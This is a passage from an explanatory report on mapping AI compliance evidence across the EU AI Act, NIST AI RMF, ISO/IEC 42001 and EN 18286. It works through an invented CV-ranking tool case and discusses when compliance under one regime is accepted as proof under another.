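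Splitting the requirements takes longer. Article 15 of the AI Act has separate duties on robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 50 has some duties for providers and others for deployers. The hiring toolkit by Punzi and colleagues has 94 checklist items, and each needed between 1 and 22 questions. Some questions are very specific, such as which languages the tool supports for CVs and how the provider checked the quality of any translation.

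The reverse check starts from each piece of evidence and looks for the requirements it supports. Butt and colleagues count it as a failure if a requirement has no linked document or a document has no linked requirement. A document with no linked requirement is mostly a waste of money, but it may also mean the company forgot to list a requirement.

### Five questions for each pair

1. Does the requirement concern an organisation, a system or a model, and does the evidence concern the same thing?
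2. Whose harm does the requirement count, and did the assessor count it too?
3. Under which conditions must the system perform, or which audience must receive the information?
4. What threshold applies, and who sets it?
5. What evidence does the requirement call for, and who checks it?

For some requirements, one of these questions has no answer, and the company can move on to the next. A duty to supply instructions, for example, sets no level of performance.

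For the first question, Buscemi and colleagues use a slightly finer division, sorting their checks by whether they examine data, a model, an organisation's processes or the final product. One activity can serve several levels, but it usually needs more than one record. Dhiman notes that an activity under the NIST framework can serve all three regimes only after a company turns it into both an organisational control and a record about the particular system.

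The fourth question has a fairly definite answer under the AI Act, even without official figures. Article 9(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Providers choose the numbers themselves, but a good test result still leaves a gap if they set no threshold before testing.

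Separating controls from tests, as Buscemi and colleagues do, helps with the fifth question. A control is a procedure or safeguard, and a test measures what happens. Five of their seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. A company could confirm that recruiters can override the CV tool, and that it logs every decision, without measuring how often recruiters disagree with the ranking.

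### Recording the relationship

Most crosswalks record only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues describe several more informative styles, including one that borrows from set theory. Think of the requirement as a set R, containing everything the company has to show, and the evidence as a set E, containing everything it does show. The evidence is sufficient if R lies entirely within E:

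**R ⊆ E**

The gap is whatever is in R but not in E. There are five possible relationships:

| Evidence compared with requirement | NIST's term | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | The evidence is sufficient |
| Broader | Superset of | The evidence is sufficient and shows more besides |
| Narrower | Subset of | All of the evidence is relevant, but something is missing |
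| Overlapping | Intersects with | Some of the evidence is relevant, and something is missing |
| None | No relationship | The company needs new evidence |

The method also requires a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out each item). Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks that contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials. One refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", and the last few words are in a different order. The sentences only overlap under a syntactic rationale. Under a semantic one, they are equal if the two words mean the same thing in their documents, but the sentence about "users" is narrower if "users" are only some of the "individuals".

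The same substitution would matter a great deal for the CV tool, because its users are recruiters and a duty to inform individuals could also include the applicants.

The functional rationale is usually the right one for compliance. A company could fully meet a requirement to "document the tool's robustness" even if the tool fails on every unusual CV, but it would not meet a requirement to "ensure the tool's robustness".

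Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-based style mainly for documents that closely resemble each other, such as two editions of a standard, where few pairs merely overlap. The AI Act and the NIST framework are less alike, so "overlapping" will be the most common entry in the table. That label alone doesn't show what is missing, which is why NIST's method doesn't automatically convert "intersects with" into a statement that one item supports the other. The table should therefore include the answers to the five questions beside each relationship.

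The five relationships also cannot record a contradiction. Another of NIST's styles includes "contrary" for this, which is worth borrowing. For example, a customer's contract that required the software company to keep all its test data for five years would conflict with the Act's rule that the company must delete sensitive data once it has corrected a bias.

### Matches in reverse and in chains

A match can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose a European requirement contains ten points, and an American customer's checklist contains four of them. A company that meets the European requirement also meets the checklist, but meeting the checklist covers only four of the ten European points. A crosswalk that only links the two items doesn't show this difference.

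Chains of comparisons are even less reliable. Suppose one document requires tests of unusual layouts and poor scans, a second requires tests of poor scans and hidden text, and a third requires tests of hidden text and password protection. The second overlaps with both of the others, but the first and third share no required tests.

Even if each document in a chain matches the next fairly closely, the first and last may share little. If three documents contain ten points each, and each shares seven with the next, the first and third may share as few as four. With a fourth such document, the first and last may share only one. A company would be relying on such a chain if it used one crosswalk to get from the NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 and another to get from there to the AI Act.

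"Equal" and "narrower" mappings are safer to chain. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. This works only if the mappers used the same rationale throughout, because two sentences with the same wording may not have the same results. When the conclusion matters, it is better to compare the first and last documents directly.

### A worked example for the CV tool

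In this invented case, the software company wants to know whether it meets six requirements of the AI Act. It has three pieces of evidence:

- an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its development and support work
- a self-assessment under the NIST AI RMF, which it wrote for its American customer
- the system card that the developer published for the model inside the tool

The self-assessment contains accuracy results for ten CV layouts and for attacks, including altered CVs and attempts to extract other applicants' data. It also describes in general terms how the tool scores CVs, and it lists risks ranked by what they might cost the company. The tool has a new chat window where applicants can ask about their application, and the self-assessment informs the customer that this window uses AI.

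The company first has to work out who must meet each requirement. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting Articles 9, 13 and 15. In Article 50, the first two paragraphs apply to providers and the next two to deployers. The notice in the chat window comes under the first paragraph, so the software company is responsible for it. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer, which is the employer (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

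If the employer put its own name on the tool, it would become the provider under Article 25, although the two companies could divide the work differently by contract.

When the company matches its evidence by heading, all six requirements appear to be covered. All three documents deal with risk management. NIST's framework has headings for transparency, explainability and security, and includes robustness under reliability. The system card has sections on several of the same subjects.

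The table below shows what happens when the company asks the five questions in order. A requirement stays in only if at least one piece of evidence has passed every question so far.

| Requirement | Who must meet it | Heading | 1. Subject | 2. Harm | 3. Conditions or audience | 4. Threshold | 5. Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Provider | Yes | Yes | No | | | |
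| Article 13, instructions for use | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Article 15(4), robustness | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | | |
| Article 15(5), cybersecurity | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Article 50(1), notice in the chat window | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | | |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | Yes | No | | | | |
| **Requirements left** | | **6** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

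Asking what each piece of evidence is about rules out two of the three, because the certificate concerns the company and the system card concerns the model. The certificate comes closest to meeting Article 9, which requires a process, but the provider has to run that process for this particular tool. Dhiman calls treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". The self-assessment is about the tool, but it doesn't help with Article 86, which entitles an applicant to an explanation of one decision, not a general description of the scoring.

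The question about harm eliminates Article 9 from the comparison. The company ranked its tool's bias against foreign names near the bottom of its list because it expected a lawsuit to cost little. NIST's framework covers harm to individuals, but nobody checked whether the company had followed that part.

The third question eliminates two more. Article 15(4) covers faults that arise when the tool interacts with other systems, but the company tested only CV layouts. Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers also consider what happens when the developer updates the model or its service goes down. For Article 50, the company needed to inform the applicants, who may not know that the chat window uses AI, but it informed only its customer.

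On cybersecurity, the company ran suitable tests, but the tool's accuracy fell to 55% on altered CVs, far outside the company's own tolerance. The tool would also have failed Article 15(4) at this point, because of the two-column layout.

That leaves Article 13, which requires instructions that accompany the tool and cover a minimum list of subjects, including human oversight and maintenance. The self-assessment contains much of what an employer needs, but it doesn't cover the whole list, and the Spanish employer never received it.

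The order of the questions affects the numbers in the middle of the bottom row, but not the final zero. That zero depends on the facts of this invented case, and a better-prepared company would keep some of its rows. Matching by heading gave the CV tool 100%. Butt and colleagues calculated that their 12 controls cover an average of 91.7% of the relevant requirements in their most complete transport systems, but they state that this does not establish readiness for compliance.

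The self-assessment is still useful, as the remaining work shows:

| Requirement | Self-assessment compared with requirement | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Overlapping | Assess the harm to applicants and reduce the risks |
| Article 13 | Overlapping | Put the results in the instructions and add the missing subjects |
| Article 15(4) | Narrower | Test model updates and outages, and fix the two-column problem |
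| Article 15(5) | Narrower | Make the tool more resistant to attacks and test it again |
| Article 50(1) | None | Add a notice to the chat window |
| Article 86 | Overlapping | Give the employer a way to find out what affected an applicant's score |

These repairs take very different amounts of work. The chat notice is one line of text, but resistance to attacks could take months of engineering, which extra documentation would not replace.

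The impact assessment behind the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may already contain part of what the company needs for Article 9. It covers the tool and harm to applicants, so it would probably have passed the first two questions. The company overlooked the assessment because it listed the certificate instead of the documents behind it.

The employer should deal with Article 86 before buying the tool. Article 13 does not guarantee the employer explanations of individual scores, so it may need a contract that guarantees them.

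### Four common errors

The easiest error is matching documents to requirements because they share a word. A typical sign is one document listed beside every requirement with that word in its title. In the CV case, a file labelled "transparency" might appear beside both Article 13 and Article 50, although Article 13 requires information for employers and Article 50 requires a notice to applicants. Replacing each heading with a full sentence that states who has to do what for whom usually exposes the mistake.

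People also mistake a completed process for a good result. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes/no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". The software company could truthfully answer yes with its 55% result. A reader can spot this error by checking whether the answer would still be yes with the worst possible test result. It also helps to check who has the duty, because the same checklist applies Article 15 to both providers and deployers, although Article 16 makes the provider responsible.

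A supplier may present a test of the model as a test of the system, often without meaning to. The model developer's test results are the same whatever the model is used for, so they cannot show how well a CV-ranking tool built on it works. If the evidence would apply equally to a competitor's product that uses the same model, it is probably evidence about the model.

The fourth error is to use a superseded text. A copy of the AI Act hosted by the software company Algolia has robustness in Article 15(3) and includes a paragraph numbered 1a. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* shows the current law, which has robustness in Article 15(4) and no paragraph 1a. Numbering like "1a" often means that the text is a draft.

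A comparison can also become outdated. In April 2026, Butt and colleagues wrote that the high-risk requirements would apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Each row should therefore include the date and source of the text.

Software is especially likely to misread marked-up copies. Osborne Clarke's copy shows additions in green and deletions in red. Copied as plain text, it loses the colours, and Article 50(7) begins "The Commission AI Office shall encourage", with the old and new authorities side by side. A language model that reads this version gets the deleted and added wording mixed together.

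### Mapping by software

Several research teams have tried to automate comparisons. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute used five language models to compare a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents. Under each of 15 headings, such as transparency and data quality, the models scored each document's similarity to the agenda from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

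The scores changed substantially depending on the model used. Three human experts also scored two of the document pairs and largely agreed. The models' scores differed from each expert's by between 1 and 2 points on average. An error of 2 points could turn a partial overlap into a near-perfect match.

The experiment probably understates the difficulty. Another language model had already extracted the relevant passages, and the experts worked from that list and from model-written summaries. If the extraction missed something, neither the experts' work nor the five models' output would have revealed the omission. However, the best models available in late 2026 are stronger than these five and may well make fewer mistakes.

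Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining the judgements of several models. This should reduce random errors but not mistakes that all the models share. A similarity score also cannot show whether the evidence is broader or narrower than the requirement.

Other studies measured different parts of the task:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) | Find references from one part of the AI Act to another | Every reference it found was real, but it missed 12.57% |
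| *ComplianceNLP* (2026) | Find gaps in compliance with financial regulation | Found an estimated 96% of gaps and missed 47 |
| *AspisAI* (2026) | Match 26 requirements across several standards and judge 11 prepared cases | Matched 23 requirements and judged all 11 cases correctly |

In the AI Act, 44 of 350 references are missing. They matter because one article often depends on another. For instance, Article 13 requires the instructions to include the level of robustness "referred to in Article 15". Software that overlooked this reference might treat the two articles as unrelated.

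The results from finance are the most encouraging, because they come from real use. The system flagged 31 possible gaps that the manual process had not, and 24 of them were real. But it also missed 47 gaps. Three of these were critical, and almost half involved chains of amendments to Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. The AI Act now has amendments too. The 96% figure is also uncertain, because nobody can count the gaps that both the software and the human reviewers missed.

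*AspisAI*'s perfect score is weak evidence. Only three of the 11 cases contained a gap, and the researchers had planted all three. Software that missed half of all gaps would still find all three one time in eight.

For now, software seems most useful for finding gaps that people have missed. A person should check every row that the software marks "equal" or "broader", because the company will rely on those rows and is unlikely to look at them again.

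### When a shared test report is enough

If the software company compared all 94 items in the hiring toolkit with its three pieces of evidence and asked five questions about each pair, it would need up to 1,410 judgements. At five minutes each, that is almost 118 hours, or about three working weeks. The six-requirement version needs at most 90 judgements, which would take a day. Scarfone and colleagues advise against always mapping at the finest level, since it can take more time than is practical and produce unnecessary detail.

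Often the company can skip the comparison. Suppose the American customer and a buyer in another country both want to know whether the tool can read unusual CVs. The company can send them the same test report, including the tested versions of the tool and model. Each can then apply its own threshold without agreeing on what "robust" means.

A shared report works when the question is about measured performance and the customer is willing to judge the results. It doesn't work for duties to inform people or manage risks, because an accuracy figure can't show whether those duties have been met. A shared report may also be better than a detailed comparison when a requirement is about to change. CEN and CENELEC have not finished the European robustness standard, so any detailed comparison with Article 15(4) will probably need revising once the standard appears.

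The full comparison is most clearly worth doing before the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, which the Act requires before a high-risk system goes on sale. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for every requirement in Articles 8 to 15, including any it left out of the comparison.

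## When compliance with one regime is accepted as proof under another

Under some laws, a provider can show that it meets a requirement by complying with a standard or another law, instead of being checked directly. This saves work, but it can leave people less protected if the definitions differ. Suppose an authority accepted a certificate for the software company's procedures as proof that its CV tool reads unusual layouts accurately. Nobody would then have a reason to test the layouts, and good candidates with two-column CVs would keep losing interviews.

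This can happen only if the accepted evidence covers less than the requirement and nobody else checks the rest. The legal effect of acceptance also varies. A presumption stands until an authority disproves it, whereas a company that relies on a defence has to prove it. A customer who accepts a certificate may not have thought about its limits.

### What following EN 18286 proves

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers that follow the standard now benefit from a presumption of conformity.

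EN 18286 specifies the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, including procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and contact with authorities. Compliance with it does not show that a particular tool is robust or that its instructions are clear. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) warn in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British standards body BSI, that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity.

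CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft shows how the standard deals with robustness. The provider needs a strategy for meeting each of the Act's main product requirements, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each one, it can choose from four approaches or combine them:

- a harmonised standard that the Official Journal has cited
- common specifications that the Commission has adopted
- another standard
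- another technical solution, which the provider may have developed itself

There is no cited standard for robustness yet, so the software company might use the methods in ISO/IEC's draft on neural networks and keep its own tolerance of 5 percentage points. EN 18286 would support a presumption that the company has a proper process for making and recording that choice, but not that 5 points is strict enough or that 79% accuracy on two-column CVs is acceptable.

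The draft limits how far a provider can exploit this, because the chosen approaches must actually "provide compliance" with each requirement. A company whose tool fails Article 15 may therefore also have failed to follow EN 18286, and an authority that discovered the layout problem could challenge both claims. But the authority has to discover it first, and a busy inspector may well start with companies that have no presumption in their favour.

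The draft's definitions are fairly protective of applicants. ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, includes customers' expectations in its concept of quality. The draft instead defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. As in the risk management draft, harm includes interference with fundamental rights and, according to a note, can be economic or psychological. A tool that unlawfully rejects qualified people would therefore lack "quality" in this sense, even if the employer using it were satisfied.

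It is also legally unresolved whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, to the extent that a standard covers them. When the draft went out for comment, Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that following the finished standard would "hopefully" bring a presumption for Article 17. The Commission's intention is fairly clear, since it asked for a quality management standard and then cited it, but a court could still read the wording narrowly. Under either reading, the presumption extends only to what the standard covers.

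CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything" and gives companies a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". The safest place to check how much of the Act the standard covers is the annex that links its clauses to the Act's requirements, since a hurried reader might conclude that it covers most of the Act. The Commission says that every cited standard will have such an annex.

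### The annexes on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Two other annexes in draft EN 18286, both informative, match its clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, points out that these annexes align clauses but do not establish that the requirements or concepts are equivalent. Like the crosswalks that NIST lists, the annexes are useful for finding existing documents.

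Naderi and colleagues go further and compare what Article 17 needs with what the two ISO standards provide:

| Article 17 needs | ISO 9001 provides | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General rules on making products | Requirements for processes, and controls the company can select |
| Data management procedures | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
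| Monitoring of the system after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

The row on incidents slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, because the standard has a control on telling users about incidents. But the Act requires a report to the national authority, and a plan for emailing customers would not ensure that the authority receives one.

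BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits if companies decide they need another standard. Still, Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high for leadership, planning, staff competence, documents and internal reviews. The software company could reuse much of its existing management system and add the procedures that apply to the CV tool itself.

They also examine whether companies without high-risk systems could use EN 18286. They think an auditor could fully assess about 47% of its clauses in such a company and a further 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% would lose their purpose because they depend on legal duties that the company doesn't have. In the standard, "quality" means meeting legal requirements, so a certificate for a product subject to few of them would show very little. A buyer might not notice the difference between that certificate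 and one for a hiring tool.

One of BSI's slides wrongly states that the Act will require a third-party assessment for any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU. As Smith explains, providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can do the assessment themselves. The software company may have good commercial reasons to buy a certificate, but the law does not require it to.

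### A European standard without the legal benefit

CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, dated 18 March 2026. JTC 21, the committee responsible for it, also wrote EN 18286. Spain has an identical edition, UNE-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026.

As with the transparency taxonomy, European adoption of a standard for managing AI does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission also says this standard's "goals and definitions" do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. If a supplier's website says the supplier holds a certificate under the standard, the Spanish employer could easily assume, wrongly, that the EU accepts it under the Act.

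The Commission prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law, so this was not a general objection to ISO. Smith also identifies a structural obstacle. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select controls from a list, whereas a harmonised standard must not leave such choices to the provider. That flexibility suits a standard meant for organisations as different as hospitals and games studios, but a legal presumption needs a fixed minimum. Without one, two providers could claim the same presumption after doing very different things.

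The company can still show an authority its ISO/IEC 42001 documents, which may be persuasive, especially if they contain the impact assessment for the CV tool. But the authority does not have to assume anything in the company's favour.

### Other shortcuts within the AI Act

The Act accepts some evidence from other regimes. Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption applies only if the scheme is cited in the Official Journal, and only to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements.

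Such a certificate would not help the software company with two-column CVs, which fall under robustness, and it might not cover all attacks. A scheme that covered passwords, encryption and software updates could leave out hidden text that raises an applicant's score. The company would then have a cybersecurity certificate but no presumption of compliance for the attack its customers are most likely to meet.

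Under Article 17 of the Act, a financial institution that provides an AI system can fulfil most of its duty to have a quality management system by complying with the EU's financial rules on internal governance. This would apply to the Spanish employer if it were a bank that built its own hiring tool and so became a provider. Those financial rules are mainly meant to keep banks sound and protect their customers, so they might seem a poor substitute for rules that protect job applicants.

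The legislators reduced this problem with three exceptions. The bank still has to set up the Act's risk management system, monitor the tool after it goes into use and report serious incidents. The shortcut therefore does not cover the parts of Article 17 that matter most to the applicants. The bank must also meet the product requirements, including Article 15.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a weaker effect because signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. Signing it also does not help the software company prove anything about its own tool.

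### Defences in US state law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. It also gave companies an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving that the defence applies.

To use the defence, the company had to discover and correct the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise comply with a recognised risk management framework. The Act named the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Other frameworks could qualify if they were substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements or stricter, but the Act did not apply this test to the two it named.

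This could have created the kind of gap described above. Because NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, the software company might have argued that it complied even though it had ranked bias against foreign names near the bottom of its list of risks. The attorney general would then have had to argue about what it means to follow a voluntary framework.

The defence was much safer because it required a company to find and correct the violation, so a company that never tested its tool for bias could not have used it. But a correction does not help applicants the tool has already rejected. If the software company took a year to find the flaw, 100 applicants would have lost interviews by then. The defence applied only to the attorney general's actions under the Act, so applicants might still have sued under other discrimination laws.

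Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as Dhiman notes. The state had already postponed the original Act's effective date to 30 June 2026, so courts probably never applied the defence. Articles that describe the defence as a current safe harbour are out of date.

Texas has a comparable clause in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback or guidelines from a state agency. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably argue that this standard is such a framework.

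For the CV tool, however, the Texas definition of discrimination matters more than the defence. The law prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that unequal effects alone do not prove intent. The software company did not mean to disadvantage people with foreign names, so it probably would not have broken this law. It could still face claims under other discrimination laws.

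California's SB 53 accepts compliance with other rules only for reports of critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rule, and then does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state law.

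This design is careful because an official compares the two rules before anyone can rely on the match, and the match covers only one duty. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but following those standards doesn't excuse them from the law. A designation by California would not apply to reports under New York's RAISE Act.

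| Legal route | What the company must show | What it gains | What it still has to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, EN 18286 | It follows the standard | A presumption about its quality management system | Robustness, transparency and other product requirements |
| AI Act, Article 42 | It holds a certificate under a cited cybersecurity scheme | A presumption about the cybersecurity the certificate covers | Accidental faults and any attacks outside the scheme |
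| Colorado's 2024 Act, now repealed | It found and corrected the violation and followed a recognised framework | A defence against the attorney general | Claims under other laws |
| Texas | It found the violation in one of the listed ways | Protection from liability under the Texas act | Claims under other laws |
| California's SB 53 | It follows a designated federal rule on incident reports | Compliance with the state's reporting duty | All other duties under SB 53 |

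### What a certificate states

Many customers accept certificates though no law requires them to. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is usually a short document. It names the organisation, the standard, the certification body and the expiry date, and includes a scope statement describing the activities the auditors examined.

The software company proposes the scope. Suppose it has also built a chatbot that answers questions from its own customers. It could obtain a certificate with either of these scope statements:

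- "AI management system for the development and support of CV-ranking software"
- "AI management system for the operation of the customer support chatbot"

In both cases, the company could truthfully put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website, but only the first certificate would relate to the tool that ranks applicants. International rules for certification bodies prohibit clients from implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope or that it certifies a product, though a badge on a web page can still give either impression.

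Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the provider also determines which AI systems its quality management system covers, so a buyer has to check that the CV tool is one of them.

The scope statement also doesn't list the controls the company applies. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, and the company records which ones it applies in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for any it leaves out. Companies often share this document only on request. The employer would learn much more from it than from the certificate, such as whether the company had excluded a control on data quality.

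Dhiman explains that certificates typically last three years, with yearly audits in between. If the developer of the underlying model released a new version every three months, the CV tool could run on 12 versions before the certificate expired. The auditors might check that the company has a procedure for testing updates and look at a few records, but they would not normally repeat the tests.

Some company announcements make the scope of a certification easier to check than others. When Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, it listed Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe as the services covered, so customers could see whether the service they used was included.

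Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and named Schellman as the certification body. It described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks from its AI systems, which is a reasonable description of a management system certificate. But if the software company used Anthropic's model, it could not cite this certificate as evidence about its own tool, because the auditors examined Anthropic's management system.

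Neither announcement included test results, and none were needed. A problem arises only when a supplier uses such a certificate to answer a question about performance. The employer can prevent this by asking for the scope statement, the statement of applicability and the tool's worst test result.

### Whether compliance has hidden failures

Compliance under one regime could hide a failure under another, but no publicly known AI case appears to show this happening. An investigator would have to show that a company passed a check under one regime and failed a requirement of another, and that someone missed the failure because they relied on the first result.

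In the EU, no authority has been able to find that a provider followed EN 18286 and breached Article 15, mostly because the requirements for hiring tools do not apply yet. Enforcement against model developers is also at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These questions are not findings of a breach, and nothing suggests that a certificate concealed the incidents.

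A closer case involves Workday, an American company that sells hiring software. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated against people aged 40 and over. Later that year, Workday announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an independent assessment against the NIST AI RMF.

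That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. The claim also goes back to applications in 2020, long before the certificate. Even if the applicants won, they would have proved only a failure under discrimination law. Showing masking would also require evidence that an employer or official had relied on the certificate instead of checking for age bias. The Grok images are also a weak example, because there is no evidence that anyone relied on xAI's safety framework to rule out that harm.

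The clearest documented case comes from medical devices. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. PIP could put the CE mark on its implants because TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had assessed its quality system under EU law. The body visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

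In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a certification body in this position had no general duty to test the devices, make surprise visits or examine the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

The PIP case shows that a company can pass checks of its quality system for years while selling a dangerous product, and that surgeons and patients can trust the mark in the meantime. It does not prove that differing definitions cause such failures, because PIP deliberately deceived its auditors. The EU later made unannounced audits compulsory for many medical devices, but most high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, will have no outside auditor to carry them out.

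The lack of AI cases may also mean that nobody has looked hard enough. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a December 2025 report on the city's enforcement of the law.

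Complying with the city's law can also leave gaps that another regime would cover. The required audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability, and the law sets no pass mark. An employer could therefore comply while using a tool that selects one ethnic group half as often as another. Anyone who read the published figures would see that disparity. Age bias would be much easier to miss, because the "bias audit" would contain nothing about it.

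The PIP case documents the general mechanism. The Workday case is a possible example that has not yet been proven. The EN 18286 and cybersecurity certificate examples are plausible predictions about rules that authorities have barely begun to apply.

### The case for recognition

Supporters of recognition argue that it leads companies to do risk management they would otherwise skip. The software company valued its expected loss from bias against foreign names at €1,000. If a proper bias test cost €20,000, a company that cared only about money would not run it. But if a certificate required the company to assess its effects on applicants and also won it a €50,000 contract, the assessment would pay for itself.

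Defences can also improve companies' incentives to test for bias. A company that tests creates records that a lawyer could use against it. A cautious legal department might prefer not to have a result like the 11-point penalty that the test found for a career break. Colorado and Texas offered protection to companies that looked for violations, which weakens the incentive to avoid testing.

Consumer representatives also see benefits. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents EN 18286 as strengthening safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and notes that the consumer group ANEC helped shape it. The standard requires a provider to plan how it will meet the Act's requirements, monitor its systems after sale and handle serious incidents. If a small company had no such procedures, introducing them would almost certainly improve how it treats applicants.

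Some evidence comes from environmental regulation. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported on more than 3,000 American industrial facilities subject to clean air law. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, spent less time in violation of the law than uncertified ones. The study is relevant to AI because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, certifies procedures and sets no limits on the harm itself. Better-run facilities may be more likely to seek certificates, and although the researchers tried to adjust for this, such adjustments are never perfect. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI.

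This argument shows that recognition is more than a way for companies to avoid the law, but it does not justify accepting a certificate as proof of something its auditors never examined. Lawmakers can keep most of the benefit of recognition by limiting it to the duties the evidence covers, as California does for incident reports, or by requiring a company to find and correct its own violations before it can rely on recognition.

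No such rules protect private customers. An employer that buys the CV tool because of a badge on a website gives the software company a reason to earn the badge, but not to fix the two-column problem. If the employer also asked for the tool's accuracy on each layout, the company would have a reason to fix that problem too.
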